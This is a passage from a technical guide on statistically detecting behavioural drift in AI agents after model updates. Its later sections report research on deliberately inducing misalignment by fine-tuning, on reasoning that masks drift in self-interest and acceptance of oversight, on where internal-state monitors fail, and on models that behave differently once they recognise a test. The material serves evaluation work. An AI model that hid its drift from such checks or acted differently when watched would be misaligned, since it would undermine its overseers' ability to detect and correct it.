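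Suppose the pilot gives σ_d² = 0.01. With 40 items and 20 runs of each on both versions, the bank's minimum detectable drift is 7.0 points. That threshold is too large if the bank's managers consider a five-point drop serious. To detect five points, the bank would need about 80 items with 20 runs each, or the current 40 with about 110 runs each. The first option takes 1,600 runs per version and the second takes 4,400, so writing another 40 items is probably worth the effort.

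The bank can leave out σ_d²/n only if these exact items are all it cares about. Its staff will ask other questions, so the term should stay in. Omitting such terms can make small differences look real. Messing reanalysed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, whose published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. These intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also counted the choice of tasks and the harness as sources of error, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

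### Rewordings are not new items

Kaplan's 30 questions each had six wordings, which makes 180 prompts. Using n = 180 in the formulas would exaggerate the precision, because the results from a question's six wordings largely repeat the same evidence. For example, if an update makes an agent more willing to skip a second signature, the change will probably appear in all six wordings of the request.

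With m wordings per item, and a correlation of ρ between the changes on two wordings of the same item, the variance of the mean change is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 2.5, and the 180 prompts give only as much information as 72 independent ones. Miller found a similar effect in MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard error of a model's score was 0.86 points when Miller treated all 2,500 questions as independent, but 1.62 points when he treated the translations of each problem as a group.

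Several wordings are still better than one. Suppose the changes also vary between wordings of the same item, with a variance of 0.02. With 30 items and the earlier variances, the minimum detectable drift is 14.8 points for six runs of a single wording and 13.2 points for one run of each of six wordings. The second design also depends less on one choice of phrase. The bank still needs to run some wordings more than once in its pilot, because otherwise it can't separate the effect of wording from run noise.

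To get the right standard error, the bank should resample whole items:

1. For each item, average the results over all wordings and runs of each version, and subtract the old average from the new one.
2. Draw 30 items at random from the 30, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Each item keeps all its wordings and runs.
3. Calculate the mean change for this draw.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval.

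When every item has the same weight, a shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the 30 item changes by √30. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

### Why rare behaviours need thousands of runs

Kaplan asks whether a rise in a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% would be a real change. The rate has more than doubled, but the difference is only half a percentage point. For independent replies, each with a variance of p(1 − p), the number needed from each version is

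2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in the rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% takes about 4,000 replies from each version. The old version would then give about 16 misaligned answers and the new one about 36. With 400 replies each, the expected counts would be 1.6 and 3.6, and the new version could easily give fewer misaligned answers than the old one by chance.

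These replies have to be independent, but replies from 100 runs of each of 40 items may not be. If one item produces nearly all the misaligned answers, the runs provide a lot of information about that item but little about how often the behaviour will occur elsewhere.

A count of zero also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the bank's agent never deletes a customer record in 800 independent runs, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true deletion rate is still about 3/800, or 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month could delete nearly 40 records a month.

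The bank can use fewer runs by testing situations in which the behaviour is more common, such as requests from an impatient manager. Distinguishing a rate of 4% from one of 9% takes about 380 replies per version, while distinguishing 20% from 45% takes about 50. The bank could then see whether the agent has become more likely to give way under pressure, but not how often it will give way on an ordinary day.

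## Comparing an agent before and after a model update

The bank now has 40 test items, knows how much its unchanged agent varies, and plans to run each item 20 times on each version. Its provider will retire the current model in two months, so the bank can still test it alongside its successor.

### Running the old and new versions side by side

The cheapest method is to compare the new agent's score with the one the bank already has for the old agent. But weeks have passed since that measurement, and the model may not be the only thing that has changed. A tool may return different results, the provider may have altered its servers, or a language model used as the scorer may have had an update of its own. The bank should therefore run the old agent again alongside the new one. Suppose it gets these scores:

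| Batch | Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | Weeks 1 and 2 | 78% |
| Repeat | Old | Weeks 7 and 8 | 72% |
| Update | New | Weeks 7 and 8 | 70% |

The repeat shows that six points of the eight-point drop occurred while the old model was still in place. Without it, the bank would have blamed the new model for the whole drop. Each batch has 800 runs, so chance would rarely move an unchanged agent's score by more than 3.8 points. Something other than the planned update has probably changed, and the bank should look for it. The remaining two-point drop could be due to chance.

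In weeks 7 and 8, every round should include both versions in random order, so that a slow server affects both equally. The rest of the procedure is the same as for the noise floor, except that one scorer now marks all three batches together, so the bank needs the full record of every original run, not only its score. If the bank wants to rewrite its instructions to suit the new model, it should test the new instructions as a separate batch. Otherwise it can't tell whether the model or the instructions caused a difference.

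*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while OpenAI still offered both. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Two runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time for March and 7.0% for June, so run-to-run variation explains only a small part of the 27%.

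A result without such a repeat is much harder to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed all its tests with the model Sonnet 4 one day and failed one of them the next, and suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure. Twenty runs on each day would have helped to separate the two explanations.

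### Following one model name over time

Sometimes the old version is no longer available by the time someone suspects a change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, starting from 14 opening prompts. Graders scored every reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful ones, such as pushing back.

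The team tested ChatGPT-5 in early October 2025 through the API, the interface that programs use to call a model. They compared the results with mid-August figures for the same model name and the same 14 opening prompts, using GPT-5's grades for both dates. ChatGPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but by October helpful behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by a similar factor.

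The August figures came from the original run of SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied the prompts. Its creator co-authored the later study, but the two runs were separate, and a difference in how they called the model could explain some of the reversal. ChatGPT-4o is a partial control because its scores were about the same on both dates, and a general change in the grader or the simulated user would probably have affected them too. OpenAI most likely changed the model behind the name, but outsiders can't rerun the August version to confirm this.

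Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website. The bank should therefore test its agent through the product its staff use.

A model's answers can also stay much the same when its version changes but its name does not. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a 44-item personality questionnaire every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024. They used two versions of the model in that period and concluded that the updates had caused no variation.

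Their statistical test is a weak basis for that conclusion. It compares each trait's highest and lowest scores with the average for the whole period, but never compares one version with the other. They also treat a non-significant difference as evidence that the means are equal. One of the ten differences, for agreeableness, was in fact significant. The scores themselves are better evidence. No trait's score differed by more than 0.28 points on a five-point scale between any two dates, so any effect on the model's self-reports was small. This is weak evidence about its behaviour, because models' questionnaire answers often fail to predict what they do.

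### Lost ability or changed formatting

A drop in a score can have several causes even when the comparison is well controlled. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June version called almost every number composite.

The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested the same models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". It argued that neither version could do the task and that the update had only changed the usual guess.

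Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the drop from 84.0% to 51.1% was measured on this balanced set. The two teams probably disagree because they chose different composites. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version could rule those out. The critics used products of two primes and excluded numbers with a factor below 30. The March version was therefore better than the June version at the easy cases, but this is poor evidence that it could test whether a number is prime.

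Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to solve 50 easy programming problems and to reply with code only. The share of replies that ran and passed the tests as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When the researchers removed this extra text, 52% of the March replies and 70% of the June replies passed. The newer model wrote better code but followed the format instruction less well.

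Newer models show the same problem. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public benchmark items, running each item 50 times on each model. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under looser scoring that tolerates differences in surface format.

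Which score matters depends on whether a program or a person receives the answer. A program that expects an exact format will fail if the model adds a sentence of explanation, while a person may not mind. For each run, the bank should separately record whether the agent made the right decision and whether its output had the format the bank's software needs.

### The reliable change index

Clinical psychologists have a standard way to judge whether one patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, describe the reliable change index:

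reliable change index = (score after − score before) / standard error of the difference

The standard error of the difference is the typical size of the change that measurement error alone would produce. If the test is equally precise on both occasions, it is √2 times the standard error of measurement. Without a real change, an index above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time.

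In Jacobson and Truax's example, a test has a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. Its standard error of measurement is 7.5 × √0.20 = 3.35, so the standard error of the difference is 4.74. A patient whose score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 15/4.74 = 3.16, which counts as reliable change.

The bank can estimate the standard error from its own repeated runs, without a reliability coefficient. With 800 runs in each batch, the standard error is about 1.9 points. The new agent's index is −4.1 against the original batch but only −1.0 against the repeat. A large index therefore shows that a score has changed, but not that the update caused the change. The index also applies only to these 40 items, because the standard error does not account for the choice of items.

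Jacobson and Truax also required the patient's score to cross a cutoff between the ranges of people with and without the problem. A bank could similarly set a minimum acceptable score before the test. A drop from 96% to 92% may be reliable and still leave the agent above the minimum, while a smaller drop could take another agent below it.

The index has several variants, and *Reliable change and the reliable change index* advises researchers to describe their method in full. It also discusses how to allow for practice effects, the gains people make from having taken a test before. The bank avoids these effects by restoring the agent's memory.

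### When the index is applied to single questions

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used the index to find which questions a model answers better or worse after an update. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small open models, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 points for Qwen, but the index marked 21.3% of the questions as reliably changed for Llama and 28.0% for Qwen. Cacioli calls this share, which includes both improvements and declines, "churn" and argues that a small average gain can hide many larger gains and losses on individual questions.

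The index is too sensitive here. Cacioli used a standard error of 0.085 for every Llama question, which gives a threshold of 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167. With ten runs, a success rate can only move in steps of 0.1, so the index flags every change of 0.2 or more. Even if the model hasn't changed, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least 0.2 about half the time for a question with a 50% success rate, and about 24% of the time for one with a 90% success rate.

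The problem comes from using one standard error for all the questions. Llama 3 was always right or always wrong on 1,430 of the 2,000 questions, and this lack of variation pulled the average noise far below the level of the other questions. For a question with a 50% success rate, the correct standard error is √(2 × 0.25/10) = 0.22, so the threshold should be 0.44.

Cacioli acknowledges that the noise differs between questions and suggests a more complex model, but still recommends as few as three runs per question because reliability is already above 0.90 with three. That figure measures how well the runs separate easy questions from hard ones, not whether they can detect a change in one question. By the same formula, the threshold for three runs would be about 0.30, so a difference of even one correct answer would count as reliable change. An unchanged question with a 50% success rate would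 show a difference at least that large 69% of the time.

Cacioli also compared the results with chance by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, at most 229 questions improved for Llama and at most 299 for Qwen, and the limits for declines were the same. We would get almost exactly these limits by tossing a coin to decide the direction of each change, with 426 changed questions for Llama and 560 for Qwen.

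The likely reason is that the shuffle kept each question's ten runs together and swapped them as a block between the old and new versions. This swap turns a gain of 0.3 into a loss of 0.3 without changing its size, so every shuffle has as many flagged questions as the real data. The test can show whether gains outnumber losses, but not whether there are more changes than noise would produce.

The paper's Llama counts are also inconsistent. Churn of 21.3% is 426 questions, of which about 220 improved and 206 got worse. Elsewhere, the paper gives 321 improvements and 270 declines, or 591 questions (29.6% of the total). The published averages would fit if 426 questions changed by at least 0.3 and 591 by at least 0.2. The difference affects the conclusion, because 321 improvements exceed the limit of 229 but 220 do not.

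Even so, some of the changes are too large to be noise. At least half of the 560 flagged Qwen questions changed by 0.9 or more, such as from one correct answer in ten to all ten. A question whose success rate had stayed the same would show a change that large at most four times in 100,000. At least 213 Llama questions changed by 0.5 or more. Chance would produce only about 83 changes of that size, even if all 2,000 questions had a success rate of 50%. Since the average scores rose only slightly, the gains and losses must have nearly cancelled out. Cacioli's main point therefore holds, but the churn rates are unreliable, especially for Llama.

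### A better test for single items

For each item, Xu and Wu used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a gap at least as large as the real one would appear if the successes and failures from both versions were pooled and divided at random into two groups. If an item's successes fall from seven in ten runs to three in ten, the test gives a p-value of 0.18. The drop could easily be due to chance, even though Cacioli's formula for Llama gives an index of −4.7, which looks like overwhelming evidence.

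Testing hundreds of items creates another problem, since about 5% of unchanged items could appear significant by chance. Xu and Wu used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. They also required a minimum change of 20 percentage points. This gave them three classes:

| Class | Rule | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Significant after correction, with a change of at least 20 points | 12% to 24% |
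| Practically equivalent | The whole 95% interval for the change lies within 20 points of zero | 54% to 80% |
| Inconclusive | Neither of these | 8% to 25% |

The shares vary across nine comparisons, which cover three updates on three benchmarks. As a check, the researchers shuffled individual runs between the versions, which breaks up real changes as well as reversing them. The procedure flagged no items in at least 95% of the shuffles, so variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the changes they found.

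In all nine comparisons, the updated agent did better on some items and worse on others. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the average score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 7.3 points, but the agent did worse on 6% of the items. On IFBench, the average rose by 1.9 points, but the agent did worse on 8.3% of the items. An operator who looked only at the averages would have missed these losses.

The shares are probably higher than most operators would see, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many items of medium difficulty. They also tested the three models one after another between 30 July and 13 August 2026, and did not retest the first. If the servers changed during those two weeks, the shuffling test would count the effect as a difference between the models.

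If evaluators could predict which items an update would make worse, they could test only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined several updates on six benchmarks and found no single signal that worked in every case. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and code.

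The bank's 20 runs per item are too few for a strict test of all 40 items. If only one item had changed, even a fall from ten successes to one would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. The bank can instead use these runs to choose the ten items that changed most, run each another 50 times on both versions, and test for changes using only the new runs. Someone should then read the failures on any item that clearly got worse.

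An operator who can afford only one run per item can still test whether the new version is worse overall. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of McNemar's test, which counts only the items that one version passed and the other failed. If the two versions are equally good, each of these items is as likely to favour the old version as the new one. If 12 out of 16 favour the old version, the one-sided p-value is 0.04. Cacioli's shuffling test relies on the same coin-toss reasoning, but here that reasoning can answer the question being asked. Kübler and colleagues also warn that some items switch between pass and fail even when the model has not changed, so the number of switches alone is not evidence that a model has become worse.

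### Three models with the same persona and memory

The studies so far mostly test models, but the bank needs to test an agent. Kang and colleagues gave three open models (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) the same persona, memory and task instructions, and measured whether replacing one model with another changed how well the agent followed rules. The models come from different developers, so swapping them is a larger change than a typical update from one provider.

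The persona described a compliance assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable. The memory recorded three occasions on which the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. Each model ran under four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent received | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The persona and memory | The agent's usual behaviour |
| Reload | The same persona and memory in a fresh session | Variation without any change |
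| Naked | No persona or memory | What the persona and memory add |
| Anchored | The persona and memory, with a note that the agent's values remain the same after an infrastructure update | Whether a reminder helps |

The 96 items combined 12 workplace scenarios with four types of pressure and two versions of the rules. Running each item five times on each of three models under four conditions gave 5,760 runs. In each run, the agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an action in a scenario and faced a challenge to that choice. Another language model judged the agent's stated commitment and whether its final choice followed the rules.

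With the persona and memory, Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. The differences between models were:

| Models | Difference in compliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek and Gemma | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |

When each model ran again without any change, its score moved by less than one point (−0.5 for GLM, −0.8 for Gemma and +0.2 for DeepSeek), and none of these differences was significant. Kang and colleagues conclude that replacements involving Gemma cause drift, while an agent keeps its identity when it moves between GLM and DeepSeek.

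The evidence for drift is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and a simple correction for the three pairs would make the 2.5-point difference non-significant and the 3.3-point difference borderline. The intervals are also about as wide as they would be if all 480 runs per model were independent, but those runs came from only 12 scenarios, so the results for a new set of scenarios could be more uncertain.

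Missing verdicts also make the comparison less certain. The judge could not classify the final choice in 80 runs, 60 of them GLM's, and Kang and colleagues left these runs out. If all the missing runs in GLM's baseline had broken the rules, GLM's compliance rate would have been about 90% or 91%, and its difference from Gemma would have been about twice as large.

The evidence that GLM and DeepSeek behave alike is also weak. The interval for their difference includes 3.5 points, which is larger than the 3.3 points that counted as drift for GLM and Gemma. The minimum detectable drift was about 3.8 points, so the test would often miss a true difference of three points. An operator who needs to prove that two agents are equivalent has to set an equivalence bound, which the next section explains, because failing to find drift does not prove equivalence.

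The agents' statements did not reveal any difference. All three models expressed a strong or absolute commitment to the rules in every run, averaging 4.90 to 4.98 out of 5, yet they broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of the baseline runs. Because the commitment score was always high, the gap between words and actions is just the violation rate. A more specific question about what the agent would do might have produced more varied answers, but the study's question could not detect drift.

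The persona and memory clearly affected only Gemma, raising its compliance by 5.8 points (interval 3.3 to 8.7), an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The effects on GLM (−0.2 points) and DeepSeek (+1.2 points) were not significant. Gemma had the lowest compliance rate of the three models without the persona and memory and the highest with them. The anchoring note had no significant effect on any model. The researchers wrote the memory themselves and kept it fixed, so these results do not cover memory that changes through use.

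A persona that makes one model more careful may therefore have no effect on its replacement. The bank can check this by also running both versions without the persona and memory. If the agent has become less careful and the persona no longer has an effect, the bank should try new instructions on the new model and then measure the agent again.

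## Testing the test with deliberately induced drift

The bank's repeated runs of the unchanged agent show how far the scores move by chance. The bank also needs to test a case in which it knows that the behaviour has changed, because even a useless test could give consistent scores for an unchanged agent. If the scorer gave every run full marks, for example, any two batches would agree perfectly.

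A scorer can get better at one of these checks and worse at the other. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports how often models used as judges recognised equivalent pairs as ties and how often they spotted real differences. Between two sets of tasks, Qwen3.8's success rate fell from 100% to 86% on equivalent pairs but rose from 92% to 98% on real differences.

Known changes also let researchers compare detection methods. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by training them a little further, deleting some of their parameters or adding random noise. They tested each version against its original 1,000 times, and each original against itself 1,000 times. The changed model got the higher reading 92% of the time with a method based on the probabilities of single words, and 67% of the time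 with one that compared the text of replies.

Predicting the result makes the check stricter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) did this for techniques that make models cheaper to run. In earlier measurements, two of these techniques had lowered quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale. The new test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but they were about twice as large as predicted. The new run used random sampling and included harder problems, so the earlier figures did not predict the size of the losses well.

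### How Kaplan made models drift

Kaplan then adapted the method to drift in three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Items | What counts as an aligned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 30, in six wordings each | Declining resources, access or influence that the task does not need |
| Acceptance of oversight | 30, in six wordings each | Accepting that the operator may stop or modify the model |
| Harmful requests | 35, in one wording each | Refusing |

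Hedged answers to the self-interest and oversight items count as not aligned. The scorer is another language model, Llama-3.3-70B.

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run on seven behaviours. Harmful training in that run lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points. Picking the behaviours with the largest drops tends to exaggerate those drops, so Kaplan wrote new items for the main experiments, where the drop was 12 points.

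The experiments used two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned both, training them further on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers, which Kaplan calls the dose, ranged from 0% to 100%. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same at every dose.

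Drift here means the difference from the model trained only on correct answers, not from the original model, because fine-tuning can change a model even when all the examples are good. Training on correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with its reasoning switched off. Measuring drift from the original model would also have counted these drops as effects of the harmful answers.

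### What the test could detect

Each version of each model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so about one in twenty 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. Two of 40 did for self-interest, which is the expected number, one of 40 did for oversight, and none did for harmful requests.

This kind of null test can't reveal a biased scorer, because the same bias affects both sets of answers. It can also miss differences between servers. The original Qwen's self-interest score varied by up to about three points from one server to another.

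The scorer was at least consistent, giving 98.5% of 600 replies the same label on a second reading. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest came from variation in the models between runs, so adding items would improve precision more than using a more consistent scorer would.

A scorer that misses some bad answers will underestimate drift, even if it marks both versions. Kaplan argues that using the same scorer for both cancels out its errors, which is true of a constant bias that adds the same amount to both scores, but not of missed answers. On a sample of medical answers, Kaplan's scorer flagged 77% of the harmful ones and none of the correct ones. If an update raised the true share of harmful answers from 0% to 50%, the measured share would rise to only about 39%.

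With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little and the minimum detectable drift for self-interest was about three points. The minimum was 6.5 to 11 points in most comparisons for Qwen with reasoning off (aligned about 85% of the time) and for Llama (about 63%). On the 35 harmful requests, the minimum was 11 to 23 points.

Reasoning-on tests have a limit of three points instead of eight, but this doesn't make them more sensitive to every change, because a model near the top of the scale loses fewer points for the same fall in its odds of success. The bank found this with items that its agent nearly always passes.

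### Showing that two versions are equivalent

When a test finds no drift, the bank needs to know how much it could have missed. It can find out in three steps:

1. Before the test, set a margin, which is the largest drift the bank would accept.
2. After the test, calculate a 90% confidence interval for the drift.
3. Take the end of the interval that is further from zero. Its distance from zero is the equivalence bound. If the bound is smaller than the margin, the bank can treat the two versions as equivalent on this behaviour.

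The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One checks for a loss larger than the margin and the other for a gain larger than the margin.

At a dose of 75% with reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score was 1.2 points lower than at 0%. The 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the equivalence bound is 2.9 points. A second model trained on the same data with a different random seed had a bound of 4.3 points. Both bounds are within a five-point margin. At a dose of 25% with reasoning off, the score dropped 4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. That drop isn't statistically significant, but the 9.2-point bound exceeds the margin, so the two versions can't count as equivalent either.

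The 75% result calls for caution for two reasons. Kaplan calculated the bounds after seeing the data, whereas the earlier Kaplan study fixed its margin in advance. The interval also leaves out differences between servers, and another three points would push the bound to 5.9, beyond the margin.

The same method applies to Kang and colleagues' comparison of GLM and DeepSeek. Their published interval implies an equivalence bound of about three points, which is tight enough for an operator who accepts differences of up to five points but not for one who accepts only two.

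The bank should check in advance whether its test is large enough to show equivalence. With 40 items and 20 runs of each, the standard error of the change is 2.5 points. Even if the agent's average had not changed, the test would show equivalence within five points only about 28% of the time. With 80 items, this would rise to about 76%.

### The drift that reasoning hid

The table shows how many points each model lost on self-interest, compared with the version trained on correct answers only. The last two columns show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

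| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 | 7% | 54% |

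With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no drift in Qwen until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the drift was clear at 50% and grew as that share increased. An evaluator who tested the 75% version only with reasoning on would have approved it, and an operator who later switched reasoning off to save money would have been running a model with clear drift.

A more detailed scoring scale did not help. Another language model graded the replies from 1 to 7, and its grades also showed almost no change at 75%, because 97% of the replies from the comparison version already had the top grade.

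The figure of 1.2 points is probably too low because of how Kaplan handled unfinished runs. If Qwen used up its limit of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. In a later experiment, Kaplan capped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and then made the model answer. The drift at 75% was then 4.4 points, large enough to detect. Runs that Kaplan cut off also seemed to show more drift than runs that finished by themselves, although this could be due to chance.

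### How much reasoning it takes

Kaplan also varied the length of the reasoning, and in a separate experiment replaced it with 256 tokens of meaningless filler. These were the losses on self-interest, in points:

| Experiment | What came before the answer | 75% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Nothing | 20.9 | 39.8 |
| Length | Up to 256 tokens of reasoning | 4.7 | 20.4 |
| Length | Up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 1.7 | 15.6 |
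| Length | Up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning | 4.4 | 16.9 |
| Filler | Nothing | 22.9 | 38.5 |
| Filler | Repeated dots | 14.9 | 30.8 |
| Filler | A repeated sentence about thinking carefully | 14.7 | 27.8 |
| Filler | Up to 256 tokens of reasoning | 4.7 | 17.5 |

Letting the model reason for a few sentences removed about four-fifths of the drift at 75% and about half of it at 100%. Most of these short runs reached the limit before the model had finished reasoning. The exact sizes of these reductions are uncertain, because the 75% version without reasoning lost 30.4 points in the main experiment but 20.9 and 22.9 points in these two experiments.

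The filler results are weaker. Filler appeared to remove some of the drift, but the difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons. Kaplan had first tried filler with real content, including a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but then most of the model's answers were about the trip.

Even dots may not be a neutral control. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that two very large models can carry out hidden calculations while they process dots. One of them, DeepSeek V3, solved 61% of a set of equation problems with filler before the answer and 31% without it. The paper cites earlier work in which small models learned to use filler this way only with special training, so it is unclear whether Qwen3.5-9B can. Still, if filler does reduce drift, the cause could be extra computation and not just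 the presence of a reasoning phase.

### Three possible explanations

Kaplan suggests that the training may have changed Qwen's direct answers more than its answers after reasoning, because the medical examples contained no reasoning. This would explain why filler might help, since any text where the reasoning normally goes could bring back the behaviour the model learned for answering after reasoning. It doesn't explain why the model's own reasoning removed much more drift than filler, or why the drift still appeared at 90%.

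Research on larger models supports the idea that a learned behaviour can depend on the format of the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of harmless conversations and computer code with hidden security flaws. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. The bank's items should therefore include the formats its agent works with, such as forms and database records.

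A second possibility is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training a chance to override what it learned from the harmful examples. This would explain why real reasoning helps more than filler, but not any benefit from filler itself. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) also gives reason to doubt that models deliberate much about safety. In four open reasoning models, the internal state at the first reasoning token already predicted fairly well whether the model would refuse a request, and the outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning. But these models had not been through Kaplan's harmful training, and reasoning might matter more in models that had.

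Finally, reasoning moves every version of Qwen towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences. We can estimate how much this matters by assuming the training cut the odds of an aligned answer by the same factor in both modes. At 75%, the drift of 30.4 points with reasoning off would then become about 12 points with reasoning on, but Kaplan measured 1.2. At 100%, the drift of 42.9 points would become about 20, compared with a measured 12.1. This ceiling could therefore explain much of the gap between the modes, especially at 100%, but not the near absence of drift at 75%.

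Kaplan also checked whether the 75% version reached a misaligned position in its reasoning and then gave an acceptable answer. It did so in only six of 349 replies. This is a rough check, because the scorer had been validated on answers but not on reasoning, but it gives no sign of deliberate concealment.

Training on the same medical answers with reasoning included would help decide between the explanations. If the drift then appeared at lower doses with reasoning on, the lack of reasoning in the original examples would be the likely cause.

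### Readings of the model's internal state

Researchers who can run a model themselves can also look for drift in its internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, developed the method that Kaplan used. For a trait such as power-seeking, they give the model some instructions that call for the trait and others that call for its opposite. The average difference between the resulting internal states defines a direction. They measure how far fine-tuning moves the model's average internal state on 115 neutral prompts along that direction.

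In Kaplan's Qwen models, the power-seeking reading rose steadily with the dose. At a 75% dose, both this reading and the self-interest score with reasoning off had moved 71% as far as they did at 100%. This agreement is evidence that the training had changed the model even though its answers after reasoning looked normal. But Kaplan took the readings with reasoning off, so they don't measure the model's state after it has reasoned.

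The readings also change after harmless training. Training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful answers did, but it did not make Qwen's self-interest answers worse. Nghiem and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models on matched safe and dangerous advice about extreme sports. In two of four models, the safe advice moved the internal readings 65% and 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, but almost never produced misaligned answers.

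The pattern across seven traits was more informative than the total distance. A monitor trained on that pattern missed 6.2% of the dangerous versions in the sports experiment and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. But it may need recalibration for a new model. When Nghiem and colleagues first applied one version of the monitor to a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous case, and it still missed 16.4% after recalibration.

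The bank can't use this method unless its provider gives it access to the model's internal state. The closest substitute is testing with reasoning off, where the provider allows it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results in either direction, since the model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it.

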